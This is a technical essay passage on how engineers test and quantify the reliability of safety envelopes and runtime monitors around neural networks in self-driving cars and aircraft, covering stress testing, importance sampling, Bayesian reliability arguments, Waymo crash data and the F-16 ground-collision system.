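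The network coped with dirt at most positions on the lens but failed at a few. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022), an earlier study of the same system, He, Schumann and Yu had found one sensitive area near the horizon and another close to the front wheel. They suspected that the network used the second area to find the centreline, although nobody had designed it to do so. Engineers could not have listed these positions in advance, even if they had listed "dirt on the lens".

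He and Schumann used the result to improve the envelope. A second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt, so their monitor switches to it when dirt appears in one of the first network's weak areas.

Tests like these cover only the faults that someone has listed. Zheng and colleagues propose using language models to help write test scenarios, with independent checks on the output. That could make the list much longer, but engineers still couldn't tell whether it was complete.

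### Replacing the network with worst-case outputs

A more demanding test replaces the network with a program that searches for commands that make the car crash. This is the testing counterpart of a proof that covers every command. If a thorough search finds no sequence of commands that defeats the envelope, the result applies to both the current network and its next version.

The 20 m rule would fail this test because the program could swerve towards a lorry 8 m away. Most heuristic envelopes have some such gap. Engineers can make the test more informative by restricting the program, for example by limiting how fast it may turn the wheels. If the limit is the steering motor's maximum speed, the result still holds for every network. But if the limit only describes how the current network usually steers, it is an assumption about the network's failures, and retraining could make it false.

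Neither fault injection nor worst-case substitution gives a crash rate. Calculating one would require knowing how often the network produces the bad outputs these tests use, and nobody knows that for a component without a failure model.

### Searching for a crash

Random trips are an inefficient way to find crashes because each is chosen without using the results of the others. Falsification methods use the outcome of each simulation to choose the next one, for example by trying situations similar to those in which the car came closer to an obstacle.

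Such a search may find crashes that hardly matter. An oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no envelope can prevent that collision. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely way to reach a failure. Their method treats the search as a game. At each time step *t*, an adversary chooses a disturbance *x*ₜ, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next movement, when the simulation is in state *s*ₜ. It receives these rewards:

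- log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) at each step, where *p* is the probability density of that disturbance in that state
- a large bonus if the run ends in a crash
- −*d* if the run ends without a crash, where *d* is how close the car came to one

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probability densities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a crash has the highest total reward. The term −*d* helps the search before it has found a crash, because it gives near misses a higher reward.

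Many simulators do not reveal their internal state, so Lee and colleagues control only the random seeds, the numbers from which a simulator generates its disturbances. The algorithm, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, works as follows:

1. Reset the simulator to the starting situation.
2. At each point, count how many seeds earlier runs have tried there. If there are fewer than *kN*^α, where *N* is the number of visits to this point and *k* and α are constants, add a new random seed to them. Then use the seed with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(log *N*/*n*). Here *Q* is the average total reward that followed the seed, *n* is how often the search has used it, and *c* controls how much the search favours seeds it has rarely used.
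3. On reaching a point that no earlier run has reached, finish the run with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards and update *Q* for the seeds chosen in step 2.
5. Save the sequence of seeds if its total reward is the highest so far. Repeat from step 1 until the budget runs out.

Engineers find what an envelope misses by running the search for crashes with the envelope switched on. Replaying the saved seeds reproduces a crash exactly, so they can study it.

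Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. It is, in effect, an envelope around the pilots. They counted a near collision when aircraft came within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations per encounter, and in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 iterations each. Plain random simulation found none in the same computing time.

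The encounters behind the 18% began in positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the search then looked for the worst outcomes, so the figure is not an estimate of risk. MIT Lincoln Laboratory separately tested a later prototype in nearly six million simulated encounters and found about 1.7 near collisions per 10,000.

Some of the failures were useful to the designers. In one, three aircraft each received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system instructed all three to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it, which suggests that the search can find real defects. Other failures occurred only when a pilot flew against the instruction for several seconds before obeying it. The simulator left out the earlier alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so some of the sudden manoeuvres it produced were even less likely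 than its probabilities implied.

In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no near collision. Lee and colleagues write that either none was possible or the algorithm failed to find one, and they can't be certain which. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) write in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* that adaptive stress testing can miss especially sparse failures and tends to return to ones like those it has already found. They propose exploring widely in a fast, crude simulator and using a detailed one more sparingly. Their early results, from a simple grid world, are weak evidence of how well this would work for a car.

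A variant of the method searches for encounters in which only one of two systems fails. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters in each direction. They found 10 in which only ACAS X had a near collision and 22 in which only the older system, TCAS, did. Engineers could use the same comparison to look for crashes caused by the 20 m rule itself, in which the car crashes with the rule but not without it. For example, the rule might make the car brake needlessly in front of a lorry.

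### Mapping the boundary

To set a monitor's limits, engineers need to know where safe conditions end, and they can't determine that from a list of crashes. Sharifi and colleagues developed a method called MLCSHE that searches for this boundary while replacing the learned component's outputs.

They tested it on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The search replaced the output of Pylot's obstacle detector with made-up detections. It could add at most two obstacles, and it set whether each was a vehicle or a pedestrian and when and where each appeared and disappeared in the image. It also set the road, weather, time of day and pedestrian density. A test counted as unsafe if the car came within 1.5 m of the vehicle ahead.

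MLCSHE keeps one population of scenarios and another of detector outputs. It simulates combinations of the two and breeds new members from those that score best. The score depends on the share of similar tests that were unsafe. Sharifi and colleagues set the boundary between safe and unsafe at 10%, since the same test can end differently when simulated pedestrians move at random. A combination scores well if the whole confidence interval for its share is close to 10%.

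The team compared MLCSHE with random search and a standard genetic algorithm, which evolves whole tests in a single population. They ran each search ten times, with a limit of 1,300 simulations per run. The table gives the average number of distinct boundary points each method found, under increasingly loose definitions of "close to 10%".

| Range that must contain the confidence interval | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
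|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% to 10.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.3% to 12.7% | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 5.5% to 14.5% | 0 | 37 | 40 |
| 1% to 19% | 0.5 | 67 | 167 |

MLCSHE was much better than the alternatives at finding a rough boundary, but not at finding a precise one. No method could have succeeded in the first row, because narrowing a 95% confidence interval to that range takes about 4,300 similar tests, more than three times the budget. A boundary at a 10% chance of an unsafe outcome is also far too lenient for a car in traffic. Lowering it to one in a million would bring back the problem of plain simulation, since engineers would need millions of runs around each point.

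The results do not depend on a particular detector, so they should still hold after the detector is retrained. However, a real detector can lose an obstacle in one frame and find it again in the next. The search could not produce that failure because it moved each invented obstacle smoothly between its first and last positions, since freely chosen positions produced tracks that jumped around unrealistically. The experiment also measured how well the methods found boundary points, but did not include building a monitor from them.

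He and Schumann mapped the boundary for their taxiing aircraft with a tool called SYSAI. The tool fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test, concentrating on conditions near the estimated boundary. This saves time, since each simulated trip down the runway takes about three minutes.

Time of day was the most revealing variable. The network was trained only on images taken at 9 am. It worked well around noon, but its success rate dropped after 2 pm, and by 3 pm, when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway, the system had effectively stopped working. He and Schumann therefore added a monitor rule that allows the system to operate only between 9 am and 2.30 pm.

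The search found a failure that the developers had apparently not foreseen, but the rule is still heuristic. It permits half an hour of operation after the drop begins, and the 2022 study found satisfactory performance only until about 1 pm. Time of day is also a poor indicator of danger. Shadows depend on the season, the clouds and the runway's direction, so a time limit that works for one simulated day may not work for another.

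### Estimating the rate of rare crashes

Importance sampling can estimate a rare crash rate with far fewer runs than plain simulation. Engineers make dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then give each crash less weight to compensate. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability density of situation *x* in real use. The method has four steps:

1. Choose another distribution *q*, called the proposal, under which crashes are common.
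2. Draw *N* situations from *q* and simulate each one.
3. Give each crash the weight *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and give runs without a crash zero.
4. Average the results over all *N* runs.

The estimate is

*μ̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) *I*(*x*ᵢ),

where *I*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if run *i* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. On average it equals the true probability, provided that *q* gives some chance to every situation that can end in a crash. Engineers do not need a failure model for the network, because they can run the real network in the simulation. They do need *p*, a description of the world around it.

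Suppose sideways gusts are the only disturbance and their strength, in standard deviations, follows a normal distribution, with gusts from the left counted as positive. The engineers have found that a gust of 4.75 or more makes the network swerve into a parked lorry that is too close for the 20 m rule to help. Such a gust has a probability of about one in a million.

They choose a bell curve centred on 4.75 as the proposal, so about half the runs end in a crash. A gust of 4.75 is about 79,000 times as common in these runs as in reality, so a crash at that strength counts as 1/79,000 of a crash. About 540 runs are enough for a standard error of 10%, compared with 10⁸ for plain simulation.

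Suppose the network also swerves into oncoming traffic when a gust of 4 or more comes from the right, and nobody knows this. The true crash probability is then about 33 in a million. But a run drawn from the proposal has only about one chance in 10¹⁸ of containing such a gust, so after 1,000 runs the engineers will almost certainly report about one in a million, with a standard error of 7%. Nothing in their data would show that this estimate is too low by a factor of 32.

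*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proved that, in examples of this form, the estimate converges to the probability of only the failures that the proposal reaches as the events become rarer, while the error calculated from the sample stays deceptively small. The engineers could protect themselves by drawing some runs from the original distribution, but would need about 32,000 on average to see a single strong gust from the right.

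This weakness matters especially when failures are poorly understood, because engineers usually build the proposal from failures they have already found. The ideal proposal would draw only crashes, in proportion to their real likelihood, but building it requires the probability that the engineers want to estimate. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), importance sampling requires many examples of failure. If engineers use adaptive stress testing to find these examples, the estimate will also miss any kind of failure that the search overlooks.

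Real driving involves many more variables than one gust. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) states that the estimator's variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of variables, although a well-designed proposal distribution can reduce it.

Arief and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on the crash rate. They train a classifier on simulated crashes and safe runs, and set its threshold so that the region it labels dangerous contains every case that actually ends in a crash. They then use importance sampling to estimate the probability of landing in that region. This probability is at least as high as the crash rate, apart from a sampling error that engineers can control. The bound still holds if the classifier is poor, although it is looser.

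The guarantee that no crash lies outside the region assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a situation is dangerous, increasing any of its variables leaves it dangerous. This is reasonable for speed in many braking problems but false for the gusts, because a strong gust from the right is dangerous and calm air is not. It is also false for the taxiing aircraft, which did badly early in the morning, well around noon and badly again in the afternoon. Engineers can sometimes restore the assumption by redefining a variable, for instance by measuring a gust's strength without its direction, but they must already know roughly where the failures are to do so.

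### Do simulated failures happen on the road?

Every result so far concerns a simulated vehicle. If simulated conditions are harder than real ones, engineers will waste time on crashes that could never happen. Conditions that are too easy are worse for anyone relying on the envelope, because testing will miss crashes that could happen.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. They report evidence that failures found in simulation may only partly recur on the physical vehicle, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one of sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even those measurements do not establish which differences between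 simulation and reality change a test's result.

A recurrence rate measured for one simulator would not carry over to another, or even to another kind of failure in the same simulator. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), how well a simulation matched a real car depended on the quantity being compared. The study used manoeuvres such as the J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way. Measures of the path's shape carried over directly, but measures of how fast the car rotated carried over only after a correction for speed, because the real car peaked at 5.6 m/s and the simulated one at 12.8 m/s. The simulated car also recorded sharp sideways accelerations while its body barely rolled, probably because its suspension was too stiff. An engineer could therefore trust this simulator to predict the car's path, but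 not whether it will roll over.

The researchers used the simulation to choose the least risky places for the real tests, since a failed J-turn can end in a rollover. That was sensible, but it meant they checked the simulator where failure was least likely. To learn whether it predicts hazards the envelope misses, engineers need to compare its results with real tests close to failure, where those tests are most dangerous.

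Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to simulate faithfully, and that reflections and materials remain a problem even with newer techniques. The 20 m rule relies entirely on laser reflections, so if every simulated surface reflects the laser cleanly, the simulated monitor will detect obstacles that the real one would miss.

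One response is to use several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of the simulators used. This filters out many simulator artefacts, but it is risky when testing an envelope. If only one simulator models weak reflections properly, a real missed hazard will appear only in that simulator, and the rule will discard it. A failure that occurs in all three may still be an artefact, because the simulators may share the same mistake.

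Engineers can measure recurrence for their own simulator by restaging a random sample of its crashes on a test track with soft targets. If 12 out of 20 recur, the estimated recurrence rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. They can use this rate to estimate how many of the simulated crashes are likely to be real, but it doesn't cover real crashes that the simulator never produces. To learn about those, they have to check whether the simulator reproduces crashes and near misses that happened on the road.

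## How much operation without an accident would be enough?

Driving on real streets avoids the question of whether the simulator is realistic. It also tests the network, the monitor and the brakes together, and can reveal harm from false alarms. But it takes a long time to show that an accident is rare.

Suppose a car has accidents at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of having none in *t* hours is e^(−*rt*). If a car has driven *t* hours without an accident, its makers can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−*rt*) = 0.05 gives *rt* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

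*t* ≈ 3/*r*.

To support a claim of at most one accident in a million hours, the makers need three million accident-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night would take about four months to reach that total. If it had one accident, the requirement would rise to 4.7 million hours.

Civil aviation has a much stricter requirement, usually less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours for each of an airliner's critical systems. Demonstrating this would take 3 × 10⁹ hours of operation without such a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this requirement leaves about a 10% chance that a given critical system will fail catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

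### Why testing more cleverly does not help much

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center considered ways to shorten the testing. Running many copies at once divides the expected time to the first failure by the number of copies. But if a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would still run for an average of 114 years before the first failure, and Butler and Finelli note that test budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

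Another idea was to find bugs, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Across the experiment's six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less.

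Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system handles one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the 10⁻⁹ level in 1.3 years. This doesn't help with a flight controller or a network that steers from camera images, because both handle ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that much faster computers now make very long simulated tests feasible. They add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the program that judges each result is correct. They also reject a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand that others had attributed to them. They say the limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing somebody will pay for.

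Their 1993 paper approached the problem from the side of belief. An assessor who starts with no opinion about a system, and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, should put the chance of another *t* hours without one at

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without an accident, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. A 50% chance of a million accident-free hours would require a million accident-free hours of testing, unless the assessor already had good reason to expect them. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that when the target is very demanding, the assessor must have most of the confidence before the test begins.

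A developer's record can provide some prior confidence. If all *n* earlier products met the target, and the new one has the same unknown chance of success, an assessor who began with no opinion should put that chance at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Nine successes out of nine give 91%. But this estimate requires evidence that all nine products met the target and that the new one is similar to them. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

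### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian assessor begins with a probability for every possible accident rate and adjusts those probabilities as evidence arrives. Nobody could justify such detailed probabilities for a neural network inside a heuristic envelope. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the accident rate is below some figure, and then calculates with the most pessimistic set of probabilities that fits the statement.

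Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, illustrates the need for pessimism with new airliner models. Suppose 90% of them have at most a 10⁻⁷ chance of an accident per flight, as certified, but the other 10% have a chance of 10⁻². A passenger on a newly certified model then faces a risk of up to

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

which is 10,000 times the certified figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the certification was wrong.

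The same numbers work for the car, with trips in place of flights. Its assessors are 90% confident that the chance of a serious accident is at most 10⁻⁷ per trip. If they are wrong, the chance is some larger number *q*, about which they claim to know nothing. Each hypothesis now counts in proportion to how well it explains *n* trips without an accident, so the risk on the next trip is at most

[0.9*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ + 0.1*q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ] / [0.9(1 − *p*)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − *q*)ⁿ], with *p* = 10⁻⁷,

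for whichever *q* makes this largest. A very dangerous car would almost certainly have crashed by now, and a slightly dangerous one adds little risk. The worst *q* lies in between, at about 1/*n*, and the formula then comes to roughly 10⁻⁷ + 0.039/*n*. With 99% confidence at the start, 0.039 becomes 0.0037.

| Trips without an accident | Risk on next trip, no prior belief | Starting from 90% confidence | Starting from 99% confidence |
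|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

If the assessors can justify 90% confidence in the 10⁻⁷ claim, then after 10,000 trips without an accident, the risk they must allow for is 25 times lower than if they knew nothing. These risks are probabilities for the next trip, so they are not directly comparable with the 95% bounds above. They also depend on the car having no accidents. One accident in 100,000 trips could reduce the assessors' confidence in the claim from 90% to about 20%.

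Regulators often ask for evidence that looks superfluous if the main claim is true. Strigini explains that they are right to, because this evidence can support a backup claim, such as "even if the 10⁻⁷ is wrong, the risk is no worse than 10⁻²". Without a backup claim, the assessors have to allow for a car that crashes on every trip, which makes the initial risk 10%. This backup claim reduces it to 0.1%. The benefit is temporary, because after about 100 trips without an accident the worst *q* is below 10⁻² anyway.

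The method can be extended to a car that changes. Suppose that after 100,000 trips without an accident the developers release a new version, and the assessors are 99% confident that it is at least as safe as the old one. They also have a backup claim that it is no worse than 10⁻³ per trip. If their doubts about the change have nothing to do with the old record, the risk on the new version's first trip is up to

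0.99 × 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

about 20 times what it was the day before. Another 10,000 trips without an accident would bring it just below 10⁻⁶. That is far fewer than the original 100,000, so the old record keeps some of its value. But the 99% needs evidence about the network and envelope together, since a network that drives better alone may crash more often inside its envelope.

The hard part is justifying the initial 90% confidence, which for a heuristic envelope has to come largely from tests whose realism is in doubt. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) wrote that he and his colleagues had refined the reasoning to allow for changes in a car or its use. He said that strong claims were still hard to prove and still depended heavily on how confident people could be before the car was in service.

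### What robotaxi mileage can establish

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the 3/*r* rule to US road deaths, which occurred at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars twelve and a half years of non-stop driving at 25 mph. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety.

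Waymo reports that its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost Kalra and Paddock's distance, but their figure assumes no deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and it says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of them. The mileage is ample for comparing less severe outcomes. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

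| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance and areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result for injuries. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall figure varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other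 companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

These results are strong evidence about the whole vehicle. If the cars averaged 20 mph, they drove about 13.6 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time support a rate below 0.6 per million hours with 95% confidence. Direct experience can therefore show that a system meets a target of one serious accident per million hours, though it cannot feasibly do so for one per billion.

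The evidence applies to the conditions in which Waymo collected it. The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets appreciable snow. The comparison also combines many software releases. Recent releases count for more because the fleet has grown, but the average could still hide a release that was worse than the one before. Waymo approves each release using separate tests and a safety case.

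Crash counts are much weaker evidence about an envelope inside the vehicle. Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles is about 0.011 per million miles. That rate could come from a network that creates 1.1 serious hazards per million miles inside an envelope that stops 99% of them, or from one that creates 0.011 per million miles inside an envelope that does nothing. The published data cannot distinguish these cases because a hazard that ends safely leaves no crash report. The crash rate also reflects another safeguard, Waymo's remote staff.

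The data are slightly more informative about false alarms. A car that often braked for nothing should be hit from behind more often than other cars. According to *Rise of the machines*, the full report of the IIHS study, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. Needless braking therefore probably doesn't cause frequent harm, although it may have caused some of the remaining collisions.

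### Counting hazards instead of hours

To learn about the envelope itself, engineers can count the hazards it faces. If it has coverage *c*, the chance that it stops *n* independent hazards in a row is *c*ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the number of successes needed for 95% confidence:

- 299 hazards without a miss support a coverage of at least 99%.
- 2,995 hazards without a miss support a coverage of at least 99.9%.

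One miss raises the first number to 473. Engineers have long assessed emergency systems by their probability of failure on demand, and Littlewood and Strigini give the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor as an example. An envelope is similar for missed hazards, but its false alarms need a separate count in hours.

This looks far cheaper than driving for millions of hours. A team that staged 20 hazards a day on a test track would finish 2,995 in 150 days. But suppose the team instead waited for the network to create the hazards in ordinary driving, at a rate of one in 1,000 hours. Collecting 2,995 of them would take three million hours, the same as demonstrating one accident in a million hours directly. This is no coincidence. The team needs about 3/(1 − *c*) hazards and waits 1/*r* hours for each, where *r* is now the rate of hazards, so the total is

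3/[*r*(1 − *c*)],

which is three divided by the accident rate.

Counting hazards therefore saves time only if the team stages them faster than the network produces them, and the saving is real only if the staged hazards resemble future ones and occur in the same proportions. Suppose the team stages 299 cases of late braking and the 20 m rule stops them all. If 5% of the network's real hazards are sudden swerves, and the rule stops only a fifth of those, it will miss at least 4% of all hazards, even though the test appeared to limit misses to 1%.

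A staged sample of hazards contains only the kinds that somebody chose to stage, but a random sample of naturally arising hazards can include kinds that nobody has thought of. If one kind makes up at least 1% of the hazards the network creates, a random sample of 299 hazards will include it with at least 95% probability.

The hazards must also be independent. Braking for the same lorry 299 times on the same dry afternoon is closer to one test than to 299, and hazards from a search algorithm are often near-repeats too. Even with a perfect sample, the results apply only to the version of the network that was tested.

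### The F-16's record

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system is an unusual safety envelope because people have counted its interventions in service. The component inside the envelope is a human pilot. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system had to record data about every automatic recovery so investigators could examine what the aircraft had been doing.

Engineers had first tried six simpler systems on the F-16, which only warned the pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the accident rate per flight hour did not change after their introduction. Warnings could not save an unconscious pilot. They also often came so early that annoyed pilots ignored them or switched the systems off, and an envelope that is switched off has zero coverage, however well it did in testing.

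The automatic system entered service in 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September of that year. According to DefenceTalk, the projection before its introduction was that installing it on about 640 aircraft would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life. The service record confirms that the hazard was real and that the envelope often works when it is needed.

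The service record is weaker evidence about coverage. AFRL states that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. To support that figure at 95% confidence from service alone, the Air Force would need 149 such emergencies without a miss. Eleven saves without a miss would support only 76%, and AFRL's total excludes any emergencies in which the system failed to save the aircraft.

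Flight tests produced far more recoveries. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours during one test programme, or about one every five minutes. If all had succeeded and were a random sample of real emergencies, they would support a claim of 99.8% coverage. But they were not a random sample, because test pilots set up the situations deliberately, whereas the pilot rescued in 2016 had passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity.

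Nuisance activations are harder to count, because the aircraft survives whether or not the recovery was necessary, and somebody has to judge which it was. AFRL's totals cover only the aircraft and pilots saved. Investigators could apply the designers' criterion and count the recorded recoveries that began more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. If 640 aircraft each flew 200 hours a year, even one needless recovery per 1,000 hours would mean 128 a year, compared with 11 aircraft saved since 2014. At that rate, pilots could switch the system off and lose its protection. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so.

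The designers also kept adjusting the envelope. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes changes after 2010 to the predicted flight paths, altitude buffers and recoveries, which were meant to widen the protection and reduce nuisance activations. Each change could alter both coverage and the false alarm rate, so earlier results are only partly relevant to the changed system.

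The F-16 is easier to assess than a car driven by a network because its designers knew which failure they were guarding against. Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to AFRL, and Lyons, Ho and colleagues attribute such crashes to pilots who are unaware of the danger or unable to avoid it. Decades of accident reports describe how these crashes happen, and the causes do not change with each software release, as the causes of a network's failures can.

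## Can a learned monitor recognise failures nobody has described?

The 20 m rule checks one quantity that its builders chose, so it catches only the failures that show up in that quantity. A learned monitor gets its criterion from data. Its builders hope that any network failure, including kinds nobody has thought of, will leave some trace that is absent in normal operation. The main kinds of learned monitor check for different traces.

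| Kind of monitor | Signal it uses | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detector of unfamiliar input | How far the input differs from the training data | Errors on familiar-looking input |
| Uncertainty estimate | The network's confidence, or disagreement among several networks | Confident errors, and errors that all the networks share |
| Check on internal activity | The values of neurons inside the network | Errors with the same activity as correct outputs |
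| Monitor trained on degraded data | Blur, haze and other damage to the input | Errors on clean input, or with kinds of damage nobody simulated |
| Forecaster of a safety violation | Recent outputs, conditions, and the machine's recent distance from a limit | Sudden violations, and harm that the limit does not represent |

### How the monitors work

Some detectors of unfamiliar input measure simple properties of an image, such as its brightness. Others use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. They reject any image that the autoencoder rebuilds badly, because this suggests its training data contained nothing similar. If the car's network learned from daytime images, such a detector would probably reject a night-time one. But a network can handle images unlike any in its training data and fail on ones that look ordinary. Adversarial images, which an attacker has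 changed too slightly for a person to notice, are an extreme case.

The simplest uncertainty estimate is the network's own confidence score, which can be high when the network is wrong. A common alternative is to train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This catches errors that only some of them make. If all were trained on images in which nobody was lying in the road, they may all miss such a person, and there would be no disagreement to trigger a warning. Other monitors flag inconsistencies over time, such as a pedestrian who vanishes in one frame and returns in the next, but they miss errors that persist.

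Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, check a network's internal activity:

1. Run the trained network on labelled inputs and record the neuron values in a layer close to the output.
2. Separate the records of correct decisions from those of incorrect ones.
3. Group similar records and draw a box around each group, using the lowest and highest value of each neuron.
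4. In operation, accept an input if its neuron values fall only in boxes from correct decisions. Mark it as uncertain if they fall in boxes of both kinds, and otherwise reject it.

The grouping matters because one large box encloses a lot of empty space. In a small example with five records, two boxes covered 28% of the space that a single box covered. If the boxes for right and wrong decisions still overlap after engineers shrink them, the network's activity in that layer does not separate the two. Engineers can therefore find the monitor's blind spots in advance only where the recorded errors reveal them.

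### A test on runway images

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026) added three monitors to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network learned from 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operating domain, using data that would come from satellite and inertial sensors on a real aircraft. The second rejected images with extreme brightness, saturation, quantity of edges or entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). The third checked whether the network's internal activity fell within ranges recorded during correct detections.

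The team tested them on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The last column below is calculated from their results, and the others are percentages of all images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
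| Internal activity | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41% of the errors. Of the images the internal-activity monitor rejected, 38% contained errors. For the other two monitors, the figure was 21% to 22%, barely above the network's overall error rate. Dario and colleagues chose a simple detector of unfamiliar input, so more advanced ones may do better. They conclude that monitors like these still reject too many inputs for use in safety-critical systems.

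The ranking changed when the team damaged the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network erred on 81.6% of images. The detector of unfamiliar input caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. The internal-activity monitor caught 6% of the errors because, Dario and colleagues explain, it depends on the same network that the noise disrupts. Under medium frosted blur, the detector of unfamiliar input missed 85% of the errors, presumably because the blur left its four image properties within their usual ranges. The two monitors together still missed 71%.

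### Theoretical limits

Better algorithms could improve these figures, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar input. The proof uses a standard framework called PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, in which a task is learnable if enough training data make a low error rate likely.

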